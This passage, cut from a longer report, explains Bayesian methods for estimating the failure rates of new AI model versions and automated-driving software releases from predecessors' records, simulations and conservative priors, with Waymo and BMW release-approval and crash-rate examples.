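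The informed part now has a mean of 34/11, or 3.1 per million, and the vague part has a mean of 5/1.1, or 4.5. Weighting them by 91% and 9% gives an estimate of 3.2.

| Failures in a simulated million | Weight of the informed part | Estimate per million |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91% | 3.2 |
| 6 | 80% | 3.9 |
| 8 | 49% | 5.8 |
| 10 | 14% | 9.1 |
| 12 | 2% | 11.7 |

With 12 failures, the mixture gives almost no weight to the old record. With 8, the posterior has two peaks, near 3.4 and 7.3 per million, and the estimate of 5.8 is less likely than either. The developer should then report both peaks, since it is still unclear from the data whether the old record applies. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, also interpret two strong peaks as a sign of unresolved conflict.

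### Choosing the weight and the vague prior

A developer unsure about *w* might want to give it its own prior. Neuenschwander and colleagues prove that this makes no difference for a single failure rate, because only the prior's average affects the result. They suggest choosing *w* from a few values instead, such as 90%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 10%.

The choice of *w* matters most when the sources disagree moderately. With 8 simulated failures, the estimate is 4.9 per million if *w* is 90% and 7.3 if it is 50%. With 4 or 12 failures, the same change in *w* moves the estimate by less than 0.4.

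In a tipping-point analysis, the developer finds the weight at which its decision would change. Suppose it will release the model only if the estimate is below 5 per million. With 8 failures, *w* would have to be at least 89% to meet that threshold. The developer can then judge whether it is plausible that the failure rate has an 89% chance of being essentially unchanged. Only 9 of OpenAI's 20 tracked rates stayed within a factor of 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a weight that high would be hard to defend without a specific reason.

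A developer that tracks many failure types can let them share one unknown weight, and a prior on that weight then does make a difference. If most types have moved away from their old rates in the simulation, the shared weight falls, and the old record counts for less for the remaining types too.

People can easily overlook how much the width of the vague prior affects the estimate. A prior spread over a huge range gives very little probability to any particular count, so almost any conflicting result will still favor the informed part. Statisticians call this *Lindley's paradox*. If the developer replaces its vague prior with Gamma(1, 0.0001), which has a mean of 1% of conversations, the informed part keeps 85% of the weight instead of 2% after 12 failures. The estimate falls from 11.7 to 5.2 per million, although the simulation results are the same.

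To avoid this, medical statisticians often use a vague prior that carries as much information as one patient. For rare failures, it should carry as much information as one failure, not one conversation. If a vague prior centered on the old rate carried only one conversation's worth of information, more than 99.9% of the weight would remain on the old record after 12 failures.

*On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues, 2026) shows that a very wide vague prior can work if the analyst also lowers the weight *w*. Many pairs of weight and width give practically the same results, so the paper recommends choosing the two together.

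### Allowing for simulator error

The mixture above gives 12 simulated failures the same weight as 12 real ones, but OpenAI's simulated forecasts missed real rates by a factor of 1.75 on average. To allow for this, the developer can work on the log scale and treat that factor as one standard deviation of simulator error. The developer also assumes that one standard deviation of change between generations is a factor of two.

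- The old record gives ln 3, with a variance of (ln 2)², or 0.48. (The count noise in the old rate is small enough to leave out.)
- The simulation gives ln 12, with a variance of 1/12 for count noise plus (ln 1.75)² for simulator error, or 0.40 in total.

Weighting each log rate by the inverse of its variance gives the old record 45% of the weight and the simulation 55%. The combined estimate is 6.4 failures per million, with a 95% range from 2.6 to 16.

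| Assumptions | Estimate per million after 4 failures (95% range) | Estimate per million after 12 failures (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 80/20 mixture, perfect simulator | 3.2 (2.1 to 5.5) | 11.7 (5.2 to 19) |
| Factor-of-two change between generations, perfect simulator | 3.6 (1.6 to 8.0) | 9.8 (5.8 to 16) |
| Factor-of-two change, 1.75-fold simulator error | 3.4 (1.3 to 9.3) | 6.4 (2.6 to 16) |

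The estimate after 12 failures drops from 11.7 to 6.4 partly because the mixture's informed part was based on the assumption that the failure rate had not changed. Under that assumption, 12 failures were almost impossible, so the mixture switched to its vague part. If generations often differ by a factor of two and the simulator is often wrong too, a simulated rate at least four times the old one would occur about 7% of the time, which is too often for such a result to justify discarding the old record.

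Simulator error accounts for more of the drop. It makes the 12 simulated failures only as informative as 2.5 real ones. If the developer added the same error to the original mixture, the informed part would keep about half the weight instead of 2%, and the estimate would be about 8 per million.

Running more simulations would help only a little, because they all share the simulator's errors. Even an unlimited number of simulated conversations would provide only as much information as 3.2 real failures, so the predecessors would still get at least 39% of the weight. Real use of the new model has no simulator error, so after 20 real failures the predecessors' share would fall to 9%.

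The lower estimate of 6.4 should not reassure the developer much, since the upper end of the range is still 16 per million. The factor of 1.75 is also an average error, and a standard deviation gives more weight to large misses. For GPT-5.4, the typical simulation error was 0.87 on the log scale, a factor of 2.4. Using 2.4 instead of 1.75 lowers the estimate to 5.0 and widens the range to between 1.7 and 15.

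### When old data give false reassurance

Old data are most likely to mislead when they are moderately wrong, because a robust prior discards them when they are very wrong. The table shows how often the invented developer's estimate would fall below 5 per million if its simulator were perfect.

| True rate per million | Simulation alone | 80/20 mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82% | 99% |
| 8 | 10% | 45% |
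| 12 | 0.8% | 9% |
| 20 | Less than 0.01% | 0.08% |

If the new model is as safe as the old one, borrowing makes the developer more likely to see that. But if the true rate is 8 per million, borrowing more than quadruples the chance of a falsely reassuring estimate.

Weru and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated drug trials with 20 patients in each group and data on 15 earlier control patients. Without the earlier data, a useless drug had a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. With an evenly weighted mixture, the chance was at most 2.4% if the earlier controls' average was within 0.1 standard deviations of the truth, and up to 5.2% if it was within 0.5. In some versions, the chance kept rising toward 100% as the conflict grew, because the mixture's vague part was also centered on the earlier data. Giving the vague part heavier tails prevented this.

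Borrowing can also hide a real improvement. *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates*, a simulation study of a survival trial, warns that poorly matched old data can bias a trial's estimates and reduce its power to detect a benefit. If the invented developer's simulation shows no failures, the mixture still gives an estimate of 2.2 per million.

Holzhauer and Weber use a different model to handle moderate conflict. They assume that the old log rates all differ from the new ones by the same amount. The prior for this amount has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, so the model borrows heavily from the old data when the rates are close and much less when they are far apart. They report that this model performs better than the robust mixture when conflict is moderate, and that both perform well when conflict is absent or obvious.

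They applied it to heart problems in trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. The older control groups had 0.009 events per patient-year, compared with 0.013 in the control groups of the rosiglitazone trials. Ordinary borrowing lowered the estimated rate for the newer control groups, which made the drug look somewhat more harmful. The robust model relied less on the older groups but led to similar conclusions.

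### Double counting

All these methods assume that the old record and the new test are separate evidence. That assumption can fail when a developer builds tests from past incidents, as OpenAI did after the internal trial of its long-running model.

Suppose 1,000 prompts each make the old model fail 10% of the time. If each is used once in service, about 100 will produce failures, and the developer turns those 100 into a test. The old model has failed on every prompt in the test only because the developer selected the prompts that way. If the developer ran the old model on them again, it would fail about 10 times. A new model that fails 10 times is therefore no better than the old one, even though it seems to have fixed 90% of the failures. To compare the two fairly, the developer needs to run both models on the test.

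Double counting can also make a forecast too confident. If the same 30 old failures are used both to set the prior and to calibrate a test score that updates it, the effect can be like setting α to 2. The estimate stays at 3 per million, but the 95% range narrows from 2.0–4.2 to 2.3–3.8. New data that disagree with the estimate would then seem to conflict with it more than they really do. The developer can avoid this by using incidents up to some date to write the tests and only later incidents to estimate the old rate.

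Adjusting the prior after seeing the new results uses those results twice. Weru and colleagues tested a prior whose vague part is centered on the new data. This artificially reduced uncertainty about as much as one more patient's data would, but they found no serious problems in their simulations. Choosing *w* after seeing the test results could do more harm, because a developer could pick the weight that makes its model look safe enough to release.

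### Combined forecasts for AI models

No AI developer seems to have published a forecast that combines earlier models' failure rates with simulation results in this way. Williams and colleagues compared the two as forecasts but did not pool them. Their Challenging Prompts forecast came closest, combining a new model's test score with earlier models' real failure rates. That forecast has its own double-counting problem, because the test prompts also came from earlier models' failures.

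The published rates allow a rough test of a combined forecast. For each of GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the forecast is the geometric mean of GPT-5.2's real rate and the simulated rate. It typically misses GPT-5.4's real rate by a factor of 2.1, which is about the same as using GPT-5.2's rates alone and slightly better than the factor of 2.4 for the simulation alone.

Combining the forecasts helps so little because the true rate was rarely between them. Both missed in the same direction in 16 of the 20 categories. Both were far too low for calculator hacking, for example. Both forecasts came from GPT-5.2's conversations, so a later change in what users asked could have skewed both. The log-scale calculation above assumes independent errors, so its ranges will be too narrow if errors like these are common.

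## Conservative claims that a new version is safer

The combined forecasts for the invented developer all needed a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. An assessor may have good reason to be 90% sure that a system meets some target, but no good reason to choose one shape of prior over another. When failures are rare, that shape can change the answer. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which researchers at City, University of London have developed since about 2011, requires only beliefs that the assessor can defend. It then finds the lowest confidence in the system that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

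### The worst prior that fits

Suppose an assessor believes with probability θ that a system's failure rate is at most ε, and has no other defensible belief. The system has to meet a looser bound, *p*. The worst prior puts all of θ at exactly ε and the rest just above *p*. A system just above *p* misses the requirement by the smallest possible margin, so it is the hardest kind of unacceptable system to expose by testing. After *n* trials without a failure, Bayes' rule gives a confidence of

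θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). American drivers have about one fatal accident per 92 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, classical statistics requires 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

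The method never supports a bound stricter than ε, however many miles the car drives without a failure, because the assessor stated no belief about rates below ε. It also requires many more miles after a failure. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a car with one fatality needs 243 million miles by the classical calculation and 3.9 billion by the conservative one, even with 90% prior confidence.

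### Adding the old system

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to a new system B that replaces an old system A. Both failure rates are unknown, but the assessor believes with probability φ that B's is no higher than A's. Several industries use informal versions of this argument, and some regulators accept them, but Littlewood and colleagues knew of no one who had assigned φ a numerical value.

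The belief is weak on its own. If A fails in exactly 1 of 10,000 trials and φ is 90%, there is still a 10% chance that B is worse than A. B might fail every time if it is worse, so its expected failure rate could be about 10%.

Littlewood and colleagues show that using what is known about A as the prior for B, as a power prior with α = 1 does, can be too optimistic even if B is certain to be no worse than A. For example, suppose A's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 10 trials or 1 in 10,000, and B then passes 100 trials. With A's distribution as the prior, B almost certainly has the lower rate, so its expected failure rate is about 1 in 10,000. But if A was bad, B could be an improved version that fails in 1 of 100 trials. That improvement would make B's remaining failures harder to detect, because B would have a 37% chance of passing all 100 trials. Allowing for this possibility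 raises B's expected failure rate to 28 in 10,000.

### How safe use of A can lower confidence in B

Suppose the required bound *p* is 1 in 10,000 and the stricter bound ε is 1 in 100,000. The assessor is 80% sure that A meets ε and 90% sure that B is no worse than A. Zhao and colleagues' theorem then gives a worst prior with three possibilities.

| A's failure rate | B's failure rate | Prior probability |
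|---|---|---|
| Zero | Just above 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| Just above 1 in 10,000 | Just above 1 in 10,000 | 20% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 70% |

B is acceptable only in the last row, so confidence in B starts at 70%. The next table shows what happens as A keeps working, before anyone has used B.

| Trials of A without a failure | Guaranteed confidence in B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 10,000 | 78% |
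| 30,000 | 83% |
| 100,000 | 72% |
| 300,000 | 26% |
| 1 million | 0.03% |

The first clean trials mostly reduce the probability that both systems are bad, so confidence in B rises. Further clean trials mainly make a perfect A more likely than an A that fails once in 100,000 trials. In this prior, a perfect A comes with an unacceptable B, so confidence in B falls toward zero.

The assessor never said that a perfect A would have a bad successor, but the stated beliefs allow it. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, expect readers to object to a prior that pairs the two. They advise checking whether the assessor left out something the evidence supports, or made a mistake in turning the evidence into formal beliefs. An absurd prior may also be the extreme case of plausible ones, and then the assessor can't dismiss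 it.

In Zhao and colleagues' car example, a new version whose predecessor has driven 69 million clean miles needs 19 million of its own if φ is 99%, but about 170 million if φ is 80%. The second figure is far more than the predecessor needed, partly because the assessor had direct grounds for confidence in the old version but only a comparison for the new one.

### Unconditional improvement

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, solved the problem with a stronger belief, which they call *unconditional improvement*. B has to have probability φ of being no worse than A whatever A's true failure rate is. Formally, for every interval *I* of possible rates,

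P(B's rate ≤ A's rate, given that A's rate is in *I*) = φ.

This rules out the prior in the example, where all the doubt about B fell on the case of a perfect A.

The two beliefs need different evidence. Suppose engineers compare randomly chosen pairs of systems, one from the old development process and one from the new, and find that the new system is at least as reliable in 90% of pairs. This supports only the weaker belief, because an old system that has run for years without failing is probably one of the old process's best, and a typical system from the new process may not match it.

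The stronger belief applies when B consists of A plus an independent safety monitor, such as one that can shut down a reactor. B then fails only on demands where A would also have failed, so B's failure rate can't be higher than A's, however good A is. The remaining doubt, 1 − φ, allows for mistakes in the design or the analysis.

The 2022 theorem describes the limit as A's failure-free use grows without end. The lowest confidence that B's failure rate is at most *p*, after *n* failure-free trials of B itself, is then

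φ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Unlimited safe use of A rules out any rate above ε, so at worst A's rate is exactly ε. With probability φ, B is no worse than A, so at worst its rate is also ε. Otherwise B's rate is just above *p*. This gives the single-system formula with φ in place of θ, so B starts its own trials with a confidence of at most φ, however long A's safe record is.

Before anyone uses B, *n* is zero and both powers equal 1, so the confidence is φ ÷ (φ + 1 − φ), which equals φ. In the example, the confidence would approach 90% instead of zero as A's record grew, and raising it above 90% would require trials of B.

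To reach 99%, B's trials have to raise the odds that it is acceptable from 9 to 1 to 99 to 1, a factor of 11. Each clean trial multiplies the odds by (1 − ε)/(1 − *p*), or about 1.00009. That takes ln 11 ÷ 0.00009, or about 26,600 trials. Classical testing alone would take about 46,000, the point at which a system that fails in 1 of 10,000 trials has only a 1% chance of a clean record. (Classical confidence is a statement about how the test would treat a bad system, not a probability that this system is good, so the two figures compare effort only.)

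| φ | Clean trials of B needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 51,100 |
| 80% | 35,700 |
| 90% | 26,600 |
| 95% | 18,300 |
| 99% | 0 |

The method requires more trials than classical testing when φ is below about 61%. The number of trials also depends on ε. If the assessor could only justify an ε of 1 in 20,000, a φ of 90% would require about 48,000 trials, because a system at ε would be harder to distinguish from one just above *p*.

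As Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues point out, the last row of the table implies that B could in theory go into service without any trials if φ is at least as high as the confidence a regulator requires. The whole case would then rest on φ. They proved the result only for unlimited use of A. In their numerical example, confidence rose steadily with A's record, so a real, finite record would support less confidence than the formula gives.

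### Building up confidence through safe use

A company can also limit the claim to a fixed period. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much future use a period of safe use can justify. The company starts with limited use, and each period without an accident supports longer or wider use in the next.

The assessor states only the probability that the system has no dangerous faults and will never cause an accident. The method assigns the remaining probability to the accident rate that makes the forecast worst. This rate is intermediate, because a high rate would probably have caused an accident already and a very low one would do little harm later. The table shows how confident the assessor must be at the start to end up 95% confident of no accident.

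| Future use, as a multiple of past safe use | Starting confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 95% |

In the last row, the past use adds almost nothing to what the assessor already believed.

These multiples refer to the amount of use, so they cover less time when use is growing. With a starting confidence of 92%, one safe year supports about five more years if the fleet stays the same size, but less than a year and a half if the company adds vehicles at a constant rate. If an AI service's use doubles at regular intervals, its safe record never supports more than about 2.6 further doubling periods, the time its total use takes to grow sixfold.

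A single accident invalidates the argument, because it disproves the belief that the system has no dangerous faults. Developers of a chatbot known to fail occasionally could therefore use this method only for a severe kind of failure that might never happen. Bishop and colleagues extend the method to systems with a tiny accident rate rather than none, but only for periods short enough that the rate has little effect.

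The calculation also assumes that the system doesn't change. A company that updates its cars often would have to show that each update leaves them at least as safe as before. Bishop and colleagues suggested using the no-worse-than arguments for this but hadn't yet worked out how to combine them with the calculation.

### Extensions in 2025

Most of this work assumes a record with no failures. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution that also covers records with some failures. It finds the lowest probability that a system will handle a given number of future demands correctly. To be about 99% sure of the next 46 demands, an assessor with a uniform prior on the failure rate needs a record of 4,602 demands without a failure. An assessor who states only three probabilities taken from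 that same prior needs between 39,000 and 47,000. The full uniform prior therefore requires far fewer demands mainly because of details of its shape that the assessor may have no reason to believe.

Their paper also covers what to do after a fix. If a system fails during a test and is repaired, keeping the failure in the count and assuming that the repair changed nothing is more cautious than starting again from zero. Under the uniform prior, a system that failed on its 1,000th demand would need 4,602 more clean demands if the count restarted, but 8,229 more if the failure still counted.

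The method for language models by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also reports a range of results from many priors. They note that, in practice, assessors still have to define what counts as a failure, measure how people use the model, and find a systematic way to state partial beliefs.

Conservative methods can still give answers that are too optimistic, because they are conservative only about the prior. In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) objects that these methods use a single accident rate for all driving conditions. A clean record from easy conditions is weak evidence about hard ones, as with the car that failed mostly in fog. Popov instead gives each condition its own rate and treats the mix of conditions as uncertain. In some examples, the forecast becomes more pessimistic than the prior even though the car has had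 no accidents.

The formulas also treat trials as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to trials that may be correlated, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can change the results significantly. If test prompts overlapped as much as in the worst benchmark described earlier, 26,600 trials would provide only as much evidence as about 4,750 independent ones. Starting from a φ of 90%, the 26,600 trials would then raise confidence to 93% instead of 99%.

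### What could justify φ for a retrained network

Salako and colleagues would base φ for a bug fix on how often similar fixes have made similar systems less reliable. They also warn against comparing several formal beliefs and then claiming to hold whichever one gives the best result. For ordinary software, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious value of φ, since programmers who try to remove a fault succeed more often than they make things worse. But at 50% the method needs more trials than classical testing, so a developer would have to justify a much higher value to benefit from the method.

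That will be difficult for a retrained neural network. A conventional fix may change a few lines of code, but retraining adjusts numbers that affect every reply, so it can remove one failure and introduce another. Only seven of the 20 failure rates that OpenAI tracked (35%) fell between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Using 35% as φ would require about 58,000 clean trials. Targeted repairs may do better than new generations, but Bishop and colleagues caution that repeated repairs to a machine-learning system might only make its failure rate go up and down.

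Even a good average wouldn't be enough to show unconditional improvement, which has to hold however good the old model was. In the exchangeable model described earlier, an excellent record for the old model is a reason to expect the new one to be worse. The successor has an 84% chance of being worse if the old model's log failure rate was one standard deviation below the average, but only a 16% chance if it was one standard deviation above.

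The drift model satisfies the condition because each change is independent of the old rate. Without a trend, φ is 50%. With the spread of changes estimated from OpenAI's rates, a φ of 90% would require failure rates to typically fall by a factor of 2.6 per generation, and the developer would need evidence that this trend will continue.

A developer has much better grounds for claiming that a new version is safer if it leaves the trained model alone and adds a filter that can only block replies. If users send the same messages, the old system would also have given every harmful reply that gets past the filter. The argument doesn't cover harm from the blocking itself, such as refusing to answer someone in a crisis. It also fails if the developer retrains the model behind the filter, because a changed learning system produces different failures for the safety system to catch, as Zhao and colleagues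 note for cars.

Mathematical guarantees on retraining could help support safety claims about a new version. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) defines an update method as safe if the network keeps a chosen property within a fixed limit on its original task, whatever new data it trains on. But a network could stay within that limit and still be worse than its predecessor, if the predecessor was far better than the limit required. Such a guarantee therefore supports the claim that the new network meets the limit more than the claim that it is unconditionally better than its predecessor.

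The developer could also run both models on the same tasks. If chance were the only source of error, the serious flags in OpenAI's replay of coding tasks would make it more than 99.9% likely that GPT-6 Astra's rate was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. For failures too rare to appear in either model's runs, the comparison is little evidence of which model is safer. If the developer uses Astra's runs to justify φ, it can't count them again among the *n* clean trials.

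## Safety evidence across software releases of automated driving systems

Developers of self-driving cars have to show that each new software version is safe. An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driver under defined conditions. A new release has not driven any miles yet, so the existing driving record comes entirely from earlier releases.

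### The miles one release would need

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this takes 275 million miles without a death, the classical figure from the previous section. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would require enough driving to observe 96 deaths, or about 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

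Fleets are now much larger. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities and reports driving over 4 million miles a week. The national death rate has also risen, to 1.20 per 100 million miles in 2024, which lowers the requirement to 250 million miles. Even so, one release would have to run on Waymo's whole fleet for about 14 months without a death to meet it.

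No release is likely to last that long. Federal recall files show that in November 2025 Waymo finished updating its cars' software to fix one fault, and in April 2026 it finished changing their maps and weather limits to contain another. The fleet could drive about 88 million miles in the 22 weeks between those dates, and the files leave out updates unrelated to recalls.

In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues object to using human deaths per mile as the benchmark for one company's vehicles. One crash can involve several vehicles, so the rate of crashes is lower than the rate of crashed vehicles. Nationally, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Counting vehicles in fatal crashes would probably raise the human benchmark and lower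 the mileage needed for a comparison, though not to a distance that a release could cover in a few weeks.

Injury crashes are common enough to test a release against human drivers much sooner. At recent rates, Waymo's cars have about 3 injury crashes in a week's driving, compared with 15 for human drivers over the same distance. A week or two of driving could therefore show that a release has fewer injury crashes than human drivers do, but the developer needs some assurance that it is safe before that driving begins.

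### How Waymo approves a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide whether a candidate release is ready. Waymo applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle platforms, according to its *Safe to Deploy*.

Six of the criteria concern engineering and risk management: hazard analysis, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, bug handling, tracking of unresolved risks, and field monitoring. The other six concern how the car is expected to drive. They cover avoiding collisions that other road users start, overall collision risk, stops that block traffic, obeying road rules, behavior near pedestrians and cyclists, and situations likely to cause severe injury.

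*Predicted collision risk* comes closest to a forecast of the failure rate. Waymo's analysts start with collisions and near-collisions from testing and from past operation. They add simulated outcomes, such as a collision that would have happened if a test driver hadn't taken over, and calculate expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity. They then assess

- how confident they are in the difference between the predicted rate and an adjusted human benchmark;
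- whether the candidate does better or worse than earlier releases, and which engineering changes explain the difference;
- how the car behaves in particular kinds of interaction.

The data come partly from the candidate and partly from approved configurations that Waymo considers "behaviorally relevant". Favarò and colleagues write that how much Waymo relies on each source may change with the scope of the update. In power prior terms, Waymo uses expert judgment to choose a new α for each release and does not publish the values.

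For collision avoidance, Waymo compares the candidate release with a model of an unimpaired, attentive human driver. The candidate is scored as better than, the same as or worse than that driver in each simulated conflict, and each group of conflicts has its own pass mark. For severe injuries, reviewers also look at how quickly testers are still finding new dangerous scenarios, which is the same idea as the discovery rate in red-teaming.

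Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how much worse a candidate release could be than its predecessor and still pass. None of the twelve criteria automatically outranks the others. Specialists report on each one, a steering committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. A single event has blocked a deployment in the past.

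The board can also introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's mileage, and allot fewer miles to cities where performance is less certain. These limits reduce the harm if the forecast is wrong. If the old release had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the new one turned out to be three times as bad, a cap of one million miles would limit the expected number of injury crashes to about two.

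### Replaying driving logs with new software

A developer with millions of recorded miles can test new software on past events in a simulator. The simulator feeds the software what the car's sensors recorded and calculates where the car would have gone. This works well until the new software drives differently from the recorded car, because the recording then no longer shows how other people would have behaved.

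Suppose a self-driving car and the car 20 meters behind it are both traveling at 15 meters per second. In the log, the self-driving car brakes, and the driver behind brakes equally hard one second later. Both cars need the same distance to stop once they brake, but the car behind first travels another 15 meters, so the cars come to rest 5 meters apart. The table shows what happens if the new release brakes one second earlier or later.

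| New release | Gap if the recorded driver is replayed unchanged | Gap if the driver still reacts after one second |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes one second earlier | Collision | 5 meters |
| Brakes at the same time | 5 meters | 5 meters |
| Brakes one second later | 20 meters | 5 meters |

In the first row, the replay shows a crash that would not have happened, because the driver behind responds to the brake lights a second too late. In the last row, it shows a margin four times as large as the real one. A developer who trusted this replay would therefore prefer the release that brakes late.

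The problem affects a large share of real crashes. Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes so far. They also show the smallest reduction compared with human drivers (48%) of any crash type with a significant difference.

The usual remedy is to replace the recorded road users with simulated ones that react. That removes the artificial crash in the example, but the forecast then depends on how realistically the simulated road users behave. Running the old and new releases in the same simulator cancels errors that affect them equally, as in the replays of chat conversations, but not errors that arise only when the car does something new.

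Simulation errors matter less when the new software prevents the conflict from starting. Waymo reports that researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The 82% figure depends more on the simulation because the software had to escape a conflict that its own movements could change.

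Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) that researchers still lack rigorous ways to measure a simulator's realism and translate it into a level of risk. They also warn against judging a release by the number of bugs that simulated scenarios helped to fix. In a study of large IBM systems, over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults might improve safety less than fixing one common fault that ordinary driving would have exposed.

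### BMW's approach

BMW's first Level 3 system drives on motorways in slow traffic, but the driver must take over when prompted. In a safety framework published in 2025, BMW's engineers and their co-authors describe how they estimated the system's remaining risk before release. They used designed experiments, field data and expert judgment to quantify the uncertainty about hazardous situations and the system's redundant components. They then used random simulation to combine these uncertainties into an estimate of total risk, and a sensitivity analysis to find which assumptions affected it most. They aimed for a positive risk balance, meaning that the system should prevent more harm than it causes.

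Waymo doesn't add up its risks in this way. Favarò and colleagues think a fully quantitative total can't currently be achieved for a system with so many different sources of harm, so Waymo's reviewers weigh the twelve criteria qualitatively. BMW's system has a much narrower task, which makes a total easier to calculate. A numerical total also lets a developer see how much the estimate changes when a new release changes one part, provided the simulation includes the ways that part can fail.

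### Crash rates after release

In September 2026, Waymo published crash rates through the end of June. They cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
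|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals reflect only chance variation in those counts, not uncertainty in the human benchmark.

The benchmark is less certain than that. It comes from police records for the same areas, which Waymo reweights toward the streets where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, Waymo also assumes that 32% of human crashes go unreported, a national estimate given without an uncertainty interval. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, outside the interval in the table. Waymo doesn't adjust for underreporting in crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries.

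The total mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies only if there are no deaths, and these miles come from many software releases. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a meaningful test of fatal crashes alone.

### What pooling assumes

Waymo's main results combine all software releases and vehicle generations. The company says it does this because dividing the miles would make each comparison less certain, and because safety researchers routinely pool data on older technologies, such as automatic emergency braking from several manufacturers. It also notes that recent driving makes up a growing share of the total miles.

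A pooled rate describes the current release only if the rate has stayed roughly constant. About 65% of the miles were driven before 2026. The pooled injury rate would be about 0.67 per million miles if every release had that rate, but also if the rate had been 0.5 before 2026 and 1.0 since.

Waymo reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes over 170 million miles, and the same reduction when the total reached 271 million. If the methods and mix of streets were similar, the reduction over the last 100 million miles must have been between about 81% and 83% for the cumulative figure to stay at 82%. The injury-crash data therefore show no sign that the latest releases were much worse on average. But a bad release that Waymo withdrew after two weeks would hardly affect a six-month average.

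The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, so the pooled figure of 82% depends on how many miles each city contributes. Where an ADS drives within a city also matters. Scanlon and colleagues cite a study of one ADS that was first tested in parts of San Francisco with a lower human crash rate than the county average. After its commercial launch, the expected human rate on the streets it used was over 30% above the county's. A release deployed during such an expansion could have more crashes than its predecessor even if it drove no worse.

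A hierarchical model can partially pool data across cities and releases while estimating separate effects for each. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) fitted such a model to 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026, most of them minor. To test it, Jang left out each of four cities in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. A model with a single rate for all cities had a total log score of −133, while the models that let cities differ scored between −28 and −30 (higher is better). This is strong evidence against treating every mile as equivalent, although the test covered only four cities.

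The city rates are rough because Jang had to estimate how many miles Waymo drove in each city during the period. Jang's estimate for Austin is 7.3 million miles, but Waymo's totals imply that the fleet drove about 10 million there in the first half of 2026 alone. Austin's high rate, an estimated 10.2 crashes per million miles, is therefore probably overstated.

The release effects are even less reliable. The crash reports contain only three version labels, and one of them covers about 99% of the crashes. Jang's estimates imply that cars with this label crashed about 14 times as often as cars with the next older one. But Waymo doesn't publish mileage by version, so the model can't tell whether a version had few crashes because its crash rate was low or because it drove few miles.

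Jang predicts 0.7 to 1.2 crashes per million miles for Miami, Boston and Denver, far below the 2.9 to 10.2 estimated for the existing cities. The formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. Adding the effect for the common version multiplies the forecasts by about six, to between 4 and 7 crashes per million miles, which is much closer to the estimates for the existing cities.

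### Whether to restart the count at each release

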